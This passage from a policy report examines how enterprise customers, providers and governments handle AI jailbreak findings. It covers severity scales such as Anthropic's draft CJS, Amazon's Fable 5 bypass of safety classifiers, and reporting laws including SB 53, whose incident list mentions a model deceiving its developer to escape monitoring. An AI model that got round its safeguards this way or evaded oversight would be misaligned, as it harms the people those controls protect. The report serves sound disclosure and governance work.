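FLARE-AI makes reports easier to send, but recipients still decide whether to answer them. Its developers tested prototypes with security researchers who filed reports on real flaws, but they have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

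### Sharing between providers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share what they learn about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. They also want providers to exchange classifier training data.

If the agreement works well, the bank could report a jailbreak to Anthropic and thereby improve the safeguards on the OpenAI model it also uses. The bank would not know whether this had happened, so it would still have to report the jailbreak directly to OpenAI to be sure. It should also ask what Anthropic plans to pass on, since the standard contract treats the bank's prompts as confidential.

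### Anthropic's promises to the government

In June, Anthropic promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It also said it would show the government its reports on attackers before publishing them, and would take part in a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities set up by a June 2 presidential order. Judging by its name, the clearinghouse deals with software flaws, so it may not handle jailbreaks.

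Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant. In June it considered Amazon's finding minor, and by that judgement it might not have notified anyone. Customers therefore cannot rely on Anthropic to tell the government about a weakness they report. Anthropic did not promise to consult the finder before telling the government, so a customer that wants to keep a finding from officials would need to ask before reporting it. Officials may also test the repaired safeguard, which would give customers a useful independent check if the government published the result.

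### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an organisation outside the providers that would accept jailbreak reports all year. It would verify the reporter's identity, have specialists judge the severity, and notify every affected provider and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would pay the reporter a reward from a fund the providers support and help them publish their findings. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

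The bank would have a single place to send reports and would get a severity grade from someone other than Anthropic. The published figures might be even more useful, because before signing a contract the bank could compare how quickly different providers fix their models. A raw count of jailbreaks could be misleading, since a popular model attracts more testers and may have more reports for that reason alone.

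The proposal has weaknesses. Providers would pay for the rewards and help write the grading criteria, which would give them some influence over how they are judged. A store of working jailbreaks would also attract thieves. And the clearinghouse could publish a provider's delays, but the proposal gives it no power to force a fix.

### A standing process at CAISI and the NSA

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes a permanent government process run by CAISI and the NSA. When a new report came in, staff would reproduce the attack and variations of it, and try it on other companies' models. They would then judge its severity, inform the rest of the government and decide what to make public. The two agencies would also meet with AI companies every month to review whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

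In June 2026, this process would have required officials to test Amazon's technique on other models before choosing a response. Anthropic made that comparison only after the government restricted Fable 5, and the results suggested the finding was minor. An earlier government test might have prevented the shutdown, although the officials most worried about the model's hidden abilities might have acted anyway.

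Smaller customers could reach the government without knowing a minister or an official. But they would give up some control over publication, which the government would have to authorise. The NSA also gathers intelligence, so foreign customers might hesitate to send it a working jailbreak. CNAS still lists cutting off public access as a possible response to a severe jailbreak, so a customer could lose access to the model it reported on.

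## How the severity of a jailbreak is scored

A customer, a provider and a government agency can disagree about how severe a jailbreak is, and in June 2026 they had no common terms for discussing it. CNAS quotes Anthropic as calling Amazon's finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" supported only by "verbal evidence", while the administration stressed that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it. These descriptions cover how many tasks the technique unblocked and who reported it, but not how much an attacker would gain.

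Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Providers will therefore always have to decide which findings to fix first, and governments will have to decide which ones justify intervention. A shared scale can help them identify which fact they disagree about, though it can't settle the facts for them.

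### The draft scale

Anthropic published its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in early July 2026 and still called it an early draft in late November. The grader scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences |
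| Breadth | On how many targets and kinds of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or nearly as easy to find |

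Capability gain measures how much hacking skill a jailbreak gives an attacker, while ease of weaponization measures how little skill with language models the attacker needs to use it. A jailbreak that takes weeks of clever prompting but produces work worthy of a top security expert would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable answers reduce capability gain. If a model lists 100 suspected flaws and only five are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to find those five.

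The grader adds the four scores, and the total determines the level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) gives the examples of a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, which is CJS-4, and a database attack copied from common tutorials, which is CJS-0.

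Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each step were fivefold, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1.

If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. This special rule is probably needed because adding points cannot otherwise bring the risk to zero. When each extra point multiplies the risk, adding points amounts to multiplying the factors together, and a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new should make that product zero.

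Under this rule, the choice between a capability gain of 0 and 1 matters more than the choice between 1 and 4. A jailbreak that scores 2 on each of the other three axes is CJS-0 if its capability gain is 0, but its total is 7 if the gain is 1 and 10 if the gain is the maximum of 4. Graders are therefore likely to argue most about whether a jailbreak gives attackers anything at all.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum severity level. The grader may not lower that level but may raise it if the scores understate the danger, for instance because the model revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak is worse in combination with another one. This rule stops a provider from lowering an awkward result once the scores are added up, but the provider can still choose low scores in the first place.

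### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, the flaw an Alibaba Cloud engineer reported to Apache in 2021. The jailbreak would have received a higher rating in December 2021, assuming no other tool or model could find the flaw then. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same model behavior would provide no capability gain and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

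In reality, the baseline changed within days. Once Log4Shell was public and attackers were using it, a jailbroken model that found it would have added little to what they could already do, although many servers were still vulnerable. A CJS level therefore needs a date, and a low level doesn't mean the flaw the model found is harmless.

### Why a real bypass can release harmless help

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as writing exploits, which security professionals also do. They are meant to allow benign work, such as debugging and installing patches. The fourth group, "low-risk dual use", includes finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction. These blocked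 requests, along with some benign ones that the classifiers also catch, make up the safety margin.

Suppose a classifier checks 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. On a lenient setting, it blocks 80 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones. On a strict setting, it blocks 98 harmful requests and 800 harmless ones, which raises the harmless share of blocked requests from 38% to 89%. Someone who got a randomly chosen blocked request past the strict setting would have bypassed a real safeguard, but the answer they received would most likely be harmless.

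A jailbreak can be called minor if a slight rewording gets a borderline request past the classifier but plainly criminal requests stay blocked. On June 30, Anthropic placed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then in this category. But a technique that people have tried only on borderline requests might also work on criminal ones, so a grader has to test it on those before calling it minor.

The margin also changes as Anthropic adjusts its classifiers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Many questions then no longer required a bypass.

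For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable, yet reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It defined false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, so the count may leave out harmless requests that the classifier blocks on purpose, even though those blocks also interrupt programmers' work.

### A likely score for Amazon's finding

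Anthropic does not appear to have published a CJS score for Amazon's finding. The scores below are inferred from the draft's rules and from what Anthropic and Moussouris have said about the paper.

| Axis | Evidence | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models could do the same tasks | 0, which ends the scoring |
| Breadth | The technique found several flaws, through one kind of request | Above 0 |
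| Ease of weaponization | The requests looked like routine software repair | Fairly high |
| Discoverability | Amazon kept the paper private | 0 |

On this evidence the finding is CJS-0. That fits Anthropic's view that the technique reached only into the safety margin.

Officials could accept every row except the first. Their worry about harder targets matters under the draft, because Anthropic wants to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. If Amazon's technique had reliably unlocked that ability, capability gain would have been well above zero, and the ease of making the requests would also have counted. The rating could then have been several levels higher.

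Under this scale, the June argument would thus have been only about the first score, which nobody could settle without a test on harder software. A cautious grader might want to raise the level while waiting for the result, but Anthropic's wording is unclear about whether anyone may do so once a zero has ended the scoring.

### Self-grading and a moving baseline

Resilient Cyber argues that a scale run by the companies whose models it rates will face the same doubts as a scoring system run by software vendors. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to take over the work, such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. OWASP is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which had reached version 0.8.

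The article's author discloses being a founding member of that project. The founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, AWS, Google and Microsoft, so the providers would still be involved after a move to OWASP, but they would work alongside people from NIST, the NSA and CISA.

Publishing the four scores for each jailbreak, with reasons, would help no matter who does the grading. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, which could be true whether there were no jailbreaks at all or a dozen of high severity.

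The moving baseline is harder to fix. Scoring a jailbreak against current tools makes sense, because blocking an answer that anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody. But the baseline includes the industry's own products. If five models are released in turn, each giving attackers slightly more help than the last, every jailbreak gets a low score when compared with the previous model, even though the fifth model offers far more help than the first.

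A provider can also change the baseline by changing what its model allows. When Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, a jailbreak that unlocked the same help no longer gave anyone an advantage. Anthropic may have been right to allow it, but the decision would have lowered the jailbreak's score without improving the safeguards. Graders could guard against this by also scoring each jailbreak against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available on January 1, 2026.

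### The discount for confidential reports

A jailbreak scores zero on discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Suppose a bank finds one that scores 2 on each of the other three axes. If the bank posts it on a forum and it scores 2 on discoverability as well, the total is 8. If the bank tells only Anthropic, the total is 6, which may put the jailbreak in a lower band.

This is a reasonable measure of present danger. A technique known only to the bank and Anthropic threatens fewer people than one posted on a forum, and a government deciding whether to withdraw a model should take that into account. In June, the rule would have supported waiting.

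The score is a much worse guide to what to fix first, because under the draft secrecy alone can bring it to zero, however easily others could find the technique. The bank's silence does not stop anyone else from finding it, and a bypass that consists of ordinary repair requests is easy to find by accident. Attackers are also getting better tools. According to CNAS, the UK's AISI developed an automated method in February 2026 that refines attacks using only a model's visible responses.

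The discount also rewards the wrong behaviour, because a finder who wants a quick fix or a high grade could get a higher score by publishing the jailbreak or threatening to. Since the discount applies only to "trusted" reporters, an established partner's report could get a lower rating than a stranger's report of the same jailbreak.

Anthropic can use its discretion to raise the level, but it doesn't have to. A simple change would be to score how hard the technique would be for someone else to find, and to record separately who already knows it. Keeping the technique confidential could then give the provider more time to build a precise fix without making the weakness look less serious.

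### The CNAS axes

CNAS proposed four axes on June 26, 2026, a few days before Anthropic outlined its scale. Three of them resemble Anthropic's axes. "Universality" corresponds to breadth, "unlocks" to capability gain, and "diffusion" to discoverability.

The fourth, "depth", has no direct equivalent on Anthropic's scale. It distinguishes jailbreaks that work for one question, those that last through a conversation, and those that let an AI agent carry out a long task. AISI's progress against Fable 5, from single questions to multi-step actions, would count directly as greater depth on CNAS's scale. On Anthropic's scale, it would have to be scored as greater breadth, on the grounds that a broad technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack.

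CNAS's measure of universality also covers more than Anthropic's measure of breadth. CNAS considers whether a jailbreak works across unrelated subjects, such as hacking and biological weapons, while the CJS scale covers only cyberattacks. A jailbreak that only helped with a biological weapon would have no CJS level.

Diffusion covers both how many people have the jailbreak and how many could reproduce it, so a privately reported jailbreak would not automatically get the lowest rating. CNAS does not separately score the effort of turning a technique into an attack. It also gives no points or formula for combining its axes, so two officials could agree on all four axes and still disagree about the overall severity. Having CAISI and the NSA assess jailbreaks would avoid letting the provider grade itself, but the agencies' parent departments may already be in a dispute with the provider.

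### Comparison with software scores

The bounty programme 0DIN publishes the weights behind its own jailbreak score. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, 25% of the score depends on the share of vendors affected and 15% on the share of models. The remaining 60% covers how well the technique adapts to different subjects and how dangerous the answers are. Suppose a jailbreak gets full marks for that 60% but works on only one of five vendors and one of ten models. It scores 6.65 out of 10:

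10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.6) = 6.65

A jailbreak that works only on the world's most capable model would therefore lose a third of its marks for not working on other models, whereas the CJS scale has no such penalty.

The software industry usually scores the severity of flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). ProperSky lists scores up to 3.9 as low, from 4.0 as medium, from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical. In FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, the base score covers qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and for every user, while other measures cover current threats and the user's own systems.

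Rapid7 lists Log4Shell with a base score of 10. The score should stay there because a server that still runs the old version of Log4j is as exposed as it was in 2021. The CJS level of a jailbreak that finds the flaw falls to zero because attackers no longer need the jailbreak. A company that mistook the CJS level for a rating of the flaw itself might leave its server unrepaired.

They also treat missing information differently. If nobody has assessed the threat or the user's systems, CVSS assumes the worst, and later evidence can lower the score. A similar assumption about capability gain would have given Amazon's finding a high provisional rating in June, which Anthropic's re-test could have lowered. The provisional rating would have given officials a reason for their caution, but starting every new report near the top of the scale could also encourage more shutdowns.

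Companies often use CVSS base scores alone to decide which flaws to fix first, and Resilient Cyber cites research that found this no better than picking at random. CISA has since replaced deadlines based on CVSS with a decision process called SSVC. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

The CJS axes do not measure whether anyone is using a jailbreak. Yet when Anthropic described the most severe class in June, its example was a jailbreak in active use against power grids or banks. A grader could raise a jailbreak's level if the provider's or customer's stored records show that it is being used.

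A single score also doesn't account for where the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber notes that the same jailbreak could do far more damage in a model that can act on a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. A bank whose AI agent can move money might have to treat a CJS-1 jailbreak as an emergency. Resilient Cyber expects that most organisations won't adjust the score for their own deployments, because most never did so with CVSS.

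## What the law requires customers and providers to report

A customer can find a jailbreak of the highest severity and have no legal duty to report it. Most reporting laws apply only after a model has contributed to serious harm, such as a death or a long power cut. A few also apply when a company learns that a model is riskier than it had believed, for instance because a safeguard fails far more often than earlier tests suggested. Hardly any apply to a weakness nobody has used. An unused jailbreak can change the known risk if it is serious enough, but the provider usually decides whether it is serious enough.

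### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The main reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which the act defines largely by their use. National Law Review lists high-risk uses including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A bank probably has a high-risk system if it uses Claude to decide who gets a loan, but probably not if it uses Claude to review code. If the bank builds the loan tool itself, the act treats the bank as the tool's provider, while Anthropic provides only the model.

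Article 26 of the act requires deployers to stop using a system and promptly tell the provider and the national regulator if they have reason to think that using it according to its instructions may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This duty can begin before anyone is harmed. A deployer could argue that the duty doesn't cover jailbreaks, because someone who tricks a model is not following the system's instructions. A regulator could reply that employees sometimes get past a safeguard by accident while using the system as intended.

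If a deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, and then the regulator. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

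Under Article 73, the provider of the high-risk system must report the incident to the regulator within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. The deadline can run from the day the deployer learned of the incident, so a customer that waits a week to tell the provider may use up nearly half of the 15 days.

The deployers' duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

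| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as credit assessment | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes certain sexual images | None | December 2, 2026 |

The amendments postponed the chapter that contains Article 26 but not the one that contains Article 73, so the providers' duty to report incidents has formally applied since August 2026. But until the rules that define a high-risk system start on the later dates, Article 73 probably covers no systems. Systems already on the market when those rules start are mostly exempt until their makers significantly change the design.

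Only the rule in the last row of the table clearly gives legal weight to a report about a safeguard. It bans AI systems that can readily make sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards and corrects "observed or reported misuse". According to the explanatory text, this includes reports that someone has got around the safeguards. A provider that ignores such a report risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its turnover, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments. The rule doesn't require the provider to notify a regulator, and it doesn't cover jailbreaks that help with hacking or weapons.

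### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

A separate part of the AI Act covers the models themselves and applies its strictest rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the providers of these models to test them against attacks, reduce systemic risks and protect them from theft. Providers must also track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

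Article 55 places no duty on customers, and it doesn't require a provider to report a jailbreak that has caused no harm. But the provider must keep reducing systemic risks, so it could break the law by ignoring a customer's report of a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. A bypass that reaches only into the safety margin would probably have no legal consequences.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all signed it. Signatories agree to keep monitoring a model after its release. The code suggests ways to do this, including collecting feedback from end users, offering anonymous reporting channels and paying bug bounties, but signatories can choose other methods.

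Signatories must also help users and the companies that build on their models to report serious incidents. The code sets a deadline for the signatory's first report to the AI Office:

| Incident involving the model | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

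Under the code, customers are therefore sources of feedback and information about incidents. But the code has no separate category for weaknesses that enterprise customers find, and it sets no deadline for providers to reply to reports of them.

The AI Office could still learn of an unused jailbreak in another way. Before releasing a model, a signatory gives the office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. Suppose Anthropic had told the office that no known technique could get Claude to plan a complete cyberattack, and a bank then found one. Anthropic would probably have to update its report. It would not have to if the bank's technique only got Claude to find a well-known bug. In cases between these two, Anthropic has to use its own judgement,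 and the bank has no right to learn what it decided.

Signatories to the code also promise not to retaliate, through the courts or by technical means, against independent outside evaluators who test in good faith and follow certain rules. A customer that finds a weakness during its own work probably doesn't count as such an evaluator, so it still needs protection in its contract.

The code is voluntary, and the amendments to the AI Act describe such codes as having "limited legal effect". A signatory can use the code to show how it complies with the act, but signing it doesn't create a presumption of compliance.

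### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

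The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a much greater catastrophic risk

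The only kind of critical safety incident that can occur without harm is one in which a model deceives its developer. A jailbreak involves a user tricking the model, so one that nobody has used is not a critical safety incident, however severe it is.

Even a jailbreak that criminals have used may not qualify. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If thieves used a jailbroken model to steal $200 million from a bank, the loss would be too small. The model must also either give expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape its developer's or user's control, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". The law doesn't define how much direction counts as oversight. A hacker who directs a jailbroken model step by step is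 arguably overseeing it, so the law may not cover the kind of attack that cybersecurity safeguards are meant to prevent.

SB 53 also excludes risks from information that people can already get in a similar form, but only if it comes from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic's June comparison of Fable 5 with rival models would therefore not be enough on its own to meet California's exclusion. Anthropic's severity scale is more lenient because its baseline of existing tools includes other AI models.

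Members of the public, including customers, may report critical safety incidents to the same office. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Each report has to explain why the event qualifies as an incident, which a customer could not do for a jailbreak that no one had used. Developers must also publish a way for people to contact them whenever they release a new model, though the law doesn't require them to answer.

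SB 53's whistleblower protections mainly cover developers' own safety staff. A developer may not punish employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents for warning the authorities about a catastrophic danger, or use a contract to prevent such warnings. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and monthly updates on the investigation. These protections don't cover a bank's engineer who finds a jailbreak in Claude. California's general whistleblower law may protect her if she reports a suspected violation of the law, but a safeguard failure is not in itself a violation.

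SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them reasonably and in good faith. If a customer showed that a safeguard against biological weapons did not work, and the provider kept telling the public that it did, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that amendments in March brought it close to SB 53. New York copied California's definition of catastrophic risk, so an unused jailbreak probably won't be reportable there either.

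New York gives developers much less time. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, according to IRMI, a publisher of guidance on insurance and risk. A detailed email from a customer could therefore start the 72-hour period before the developer finishes its own investigation. As in California, the limit is 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and members of the public may also report incidents. The state's attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

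The amendments removed the original act's protection against retaliation for developers' employees and contractors, as well as its ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley notes that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the act and can consider adding reporting requirements. The department also supervises many banks, so it may be more interested than other regulators in weaknesses that banks find.

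### The executive order and Gold Eagle

No federal law appears to require AI companies or their customers to report jailbreaks. The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), relies on voluntary cooperation. Developers can let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access. This part of the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used separate export powers against Fable 5.

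The order also created the vulnerability clearinghouse that Anthropic has promised to join. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle. It coordinates the search for "software vulnerabilities", confirms them and helps distribute patches. Neither the order nor the launch announcement mentions jailbreaks. Even if a jailbreak counts as a software flaw, Gold Eagle is designed for flaws that many organisations have to patch on their own systems, whereas only the provider can repair the safeguards on a hosted model.

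*The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, takes a broader view of what companies will share, including "model behavior". It argues that they will hesitate unless Congress protects them from lawsuits, as it did in 2015 for other information about cyber threats. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists questions the announcement left open, including who can take part and whether participants may warn their own customers about a flaw.

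Another federal process might suit jailbreaks better. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reported in June that the Office of the National Cyber Director was developing rules for disclosing sensitive AI-generated findings that could help both attackers and defenders. It is unclear whether the rules will cover weaknesses in the AI models themselves.

### A bank with an unused jailbreak

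In the earlier example, a bank was using Claude to review its payment software when an engineer's reworded request produced code that exploits a flaw. Suppose the bank operates in Germany, California and New York, and finds no sign that anyone has misused the technique.

| Regime | Must the bank tell anyone? | Must Anthropic tell anyone? | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, because code review is probably not a high-risk use | No, because there is no serious incident | How serious a jailbreak must be before Anthropic has to act on it |
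| EU Code of Practice | No, because it binds only providers that sign it | The AI Office, if the jailbreak undermines Anthropic's earlier risk report | Where that line falls |
| SB 53 | No | No | Whether an attack directed by a human could ever qualify |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Probably not | Whether the regulator will add further duties |
| Executive order | No | No | Whether Gold Eagle would accept a jailbreak |

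The bank's contract may still require it to tell Anthropic, and the bank can use any of the voluntary reporting channels. Anthropic has promised to notify US officials of significant jailbreaks, which is more than any of these laws would require in this case.

The flaw in the payment software is a separate finding. If another company makes the software, the bank can report the flaw to that company, and Gold Eagle might accept it too. *Policy Pulse* notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to report flaws within 24 hours from September 11, 2026, but this rule too applies only once attackers are exploiting a flaw.

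If the bank had built a loan-scoring tool on Claude and launched it after December 2, 2027, it would be the tool's provider and would have to report serious incidents itself, such as a failure that led to unlawful discrimination against applicants. It would also need a written agreement with Anthropic on the information and technical access required to comply. If the bank had instead bought the tool from another company, it would be a deployer and would have to warn that company and the regulator about risks. EU law lets banks meet the act's monitoring duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance, but the wording leaves some doubt about whether this also covers the duty to report.

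Now suppose the bank keeps quiet about the original jailbreak, and a month later criminals discover the same technique and use it to break into a hospital in Lyon. The attack takes down the hospital's systems, and a patient dies as a result. Once Anthropic learns that Claude contributed to the death, it has to report a serious incident to the AI Office, within ten days under the Code of Practice. It would probably not have to report the death in California or New York, because one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk. None of these laws would require the bank to disclose that it had known about the jailbreak.

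## Whether customer findings should count in safety frameworks

No law would oblige the bank or Anthropic to report the unused jailbreak, so its effect depends mostly on Anthropic's own rules, above all its frontier safety framework. Under such a framework, engineers can use a customer's finding to repair a safeguard, and risk assessors can treat it as evidence of how well the safeguard works. A framework can also require the provider to re-test the safeguard or restrict the model in response to a finding. Anthropic's policy allows the first two uses but contains no such requirement.

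### What the frameworks accept now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers tests by Anthropic and, "as appropriate", by outsiders. It also discusses the safeguards, their effectiveness and anything else relevant to the risk. A report could include a customer's finding, but the policy doesn't require this. The policy relies on red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence to keep track of jailbreaks.

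Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes this evidence for safeguards against biological weapons. The company paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and its bounty program had an average of more than 100 active participants a month. It also hired firms to search the dark web for jailbreaks on sale. Users could report harmful answers within the product, which Anthropic listed as a baseline protection for its less capable models.

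Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or if a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A failed safeguard on an existing model does not require one, so if a customer reports a finding just after a Risk Report, Anthropic could take six months to assess it publicly. Anthropic can act sooner, as it did in June, and can pause a model at any time. Customers cannot make it reconsider, but its own staff can report a suspected breach of the policy, which Anthropic must then investigate promptly.

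Customers may once have had a stronger argument for counting their findings. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. A customer who showed that a required safeguard did not work could have appealed to that commitment. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the new version separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

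The current policy also sets no threshold for cyberattacks. Its four thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI systems and automated research. Anthropic can add other threats to a Risk Report, but the policy prescribes no particular safeguards against cyberattacks, the danger that Amazon's finding concerned.

New information about a safeguard can change a published risk assessment. In February, Anthropic judged that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic downgraded this assessment in August. Anthropic's biological classifiers had been off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors.

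*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the other large providers' policies in force in December 2025.

| Provider | What the policy looks at | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whether a model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and at "Critical" during development too |
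| Google DeepMind | Whether a model reaches a "Critical Capability Level" | The model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless there are mitigations |
| Microsoft | Whether a dangerous capability is low, medium, high or critical | The rating informs decisions on safeguards and release |
| Amazon | Whether tests show that a model has crossed a critical threshold | The development team applies "appropriate safeguards" |

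All four policies start from the model's capabilities, which a jailbreak does not change. A jailbreak is evidence about whether the safeguards are good enough, but the policies leave that judgment to the company by using words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriate". METR found that all four, like Anthropic's, include conditions for halting a release and rules on when to run evaluations, which typically continue after release. New evidence can therefore matter, but none of the nine common elements that METR identified concerns reports from customers. The EU Code of Practice comes closer to requiring a response to customer findings, because a provider must update its report to the AI Office if a finding undermines its case for release.

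### Repair, evidence or trigger

Using customer findings to repair safeguards requires the least formality. In a non-binding plan from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) said it would regularly update its classifiers with what it learned from bounties and red-teaming. By February 2026, its response to a jailbreak depended on how widely known the technique was, how well it worked, what a fix would require and how much the fix would disrupt legitimate users. Anthropic used Amazon's report for repair when it trained a new classifier. But a provider can repair a safeguard without changing its published assessment of how well the safeguard works.

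A finding counts as evidence if it could change the risk assessment. In its February report, Anthropic assumes that an amateur trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about jailbreaks that work on many questions without making the model less capable. A bypass that kept working throughout a long project could overturn the assessment, while one that produced a single useful answer would hardly change it.

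The quality of the answers matters too, because some jailbreaks make a model much less competent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. A customer's report that the model answered is therefore incomplete without an assessment of how good the answers were.

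If a customer finding automatically triggers action, the provider loses some discretion, so the finding should have to meet a higher standard of proof. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model that hundreds of millions of people use. That is a good argument against automatic withdrawal, but a much weaker one against automatic re-testing, because re-testing doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

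### What 198,000 failed attempts can show

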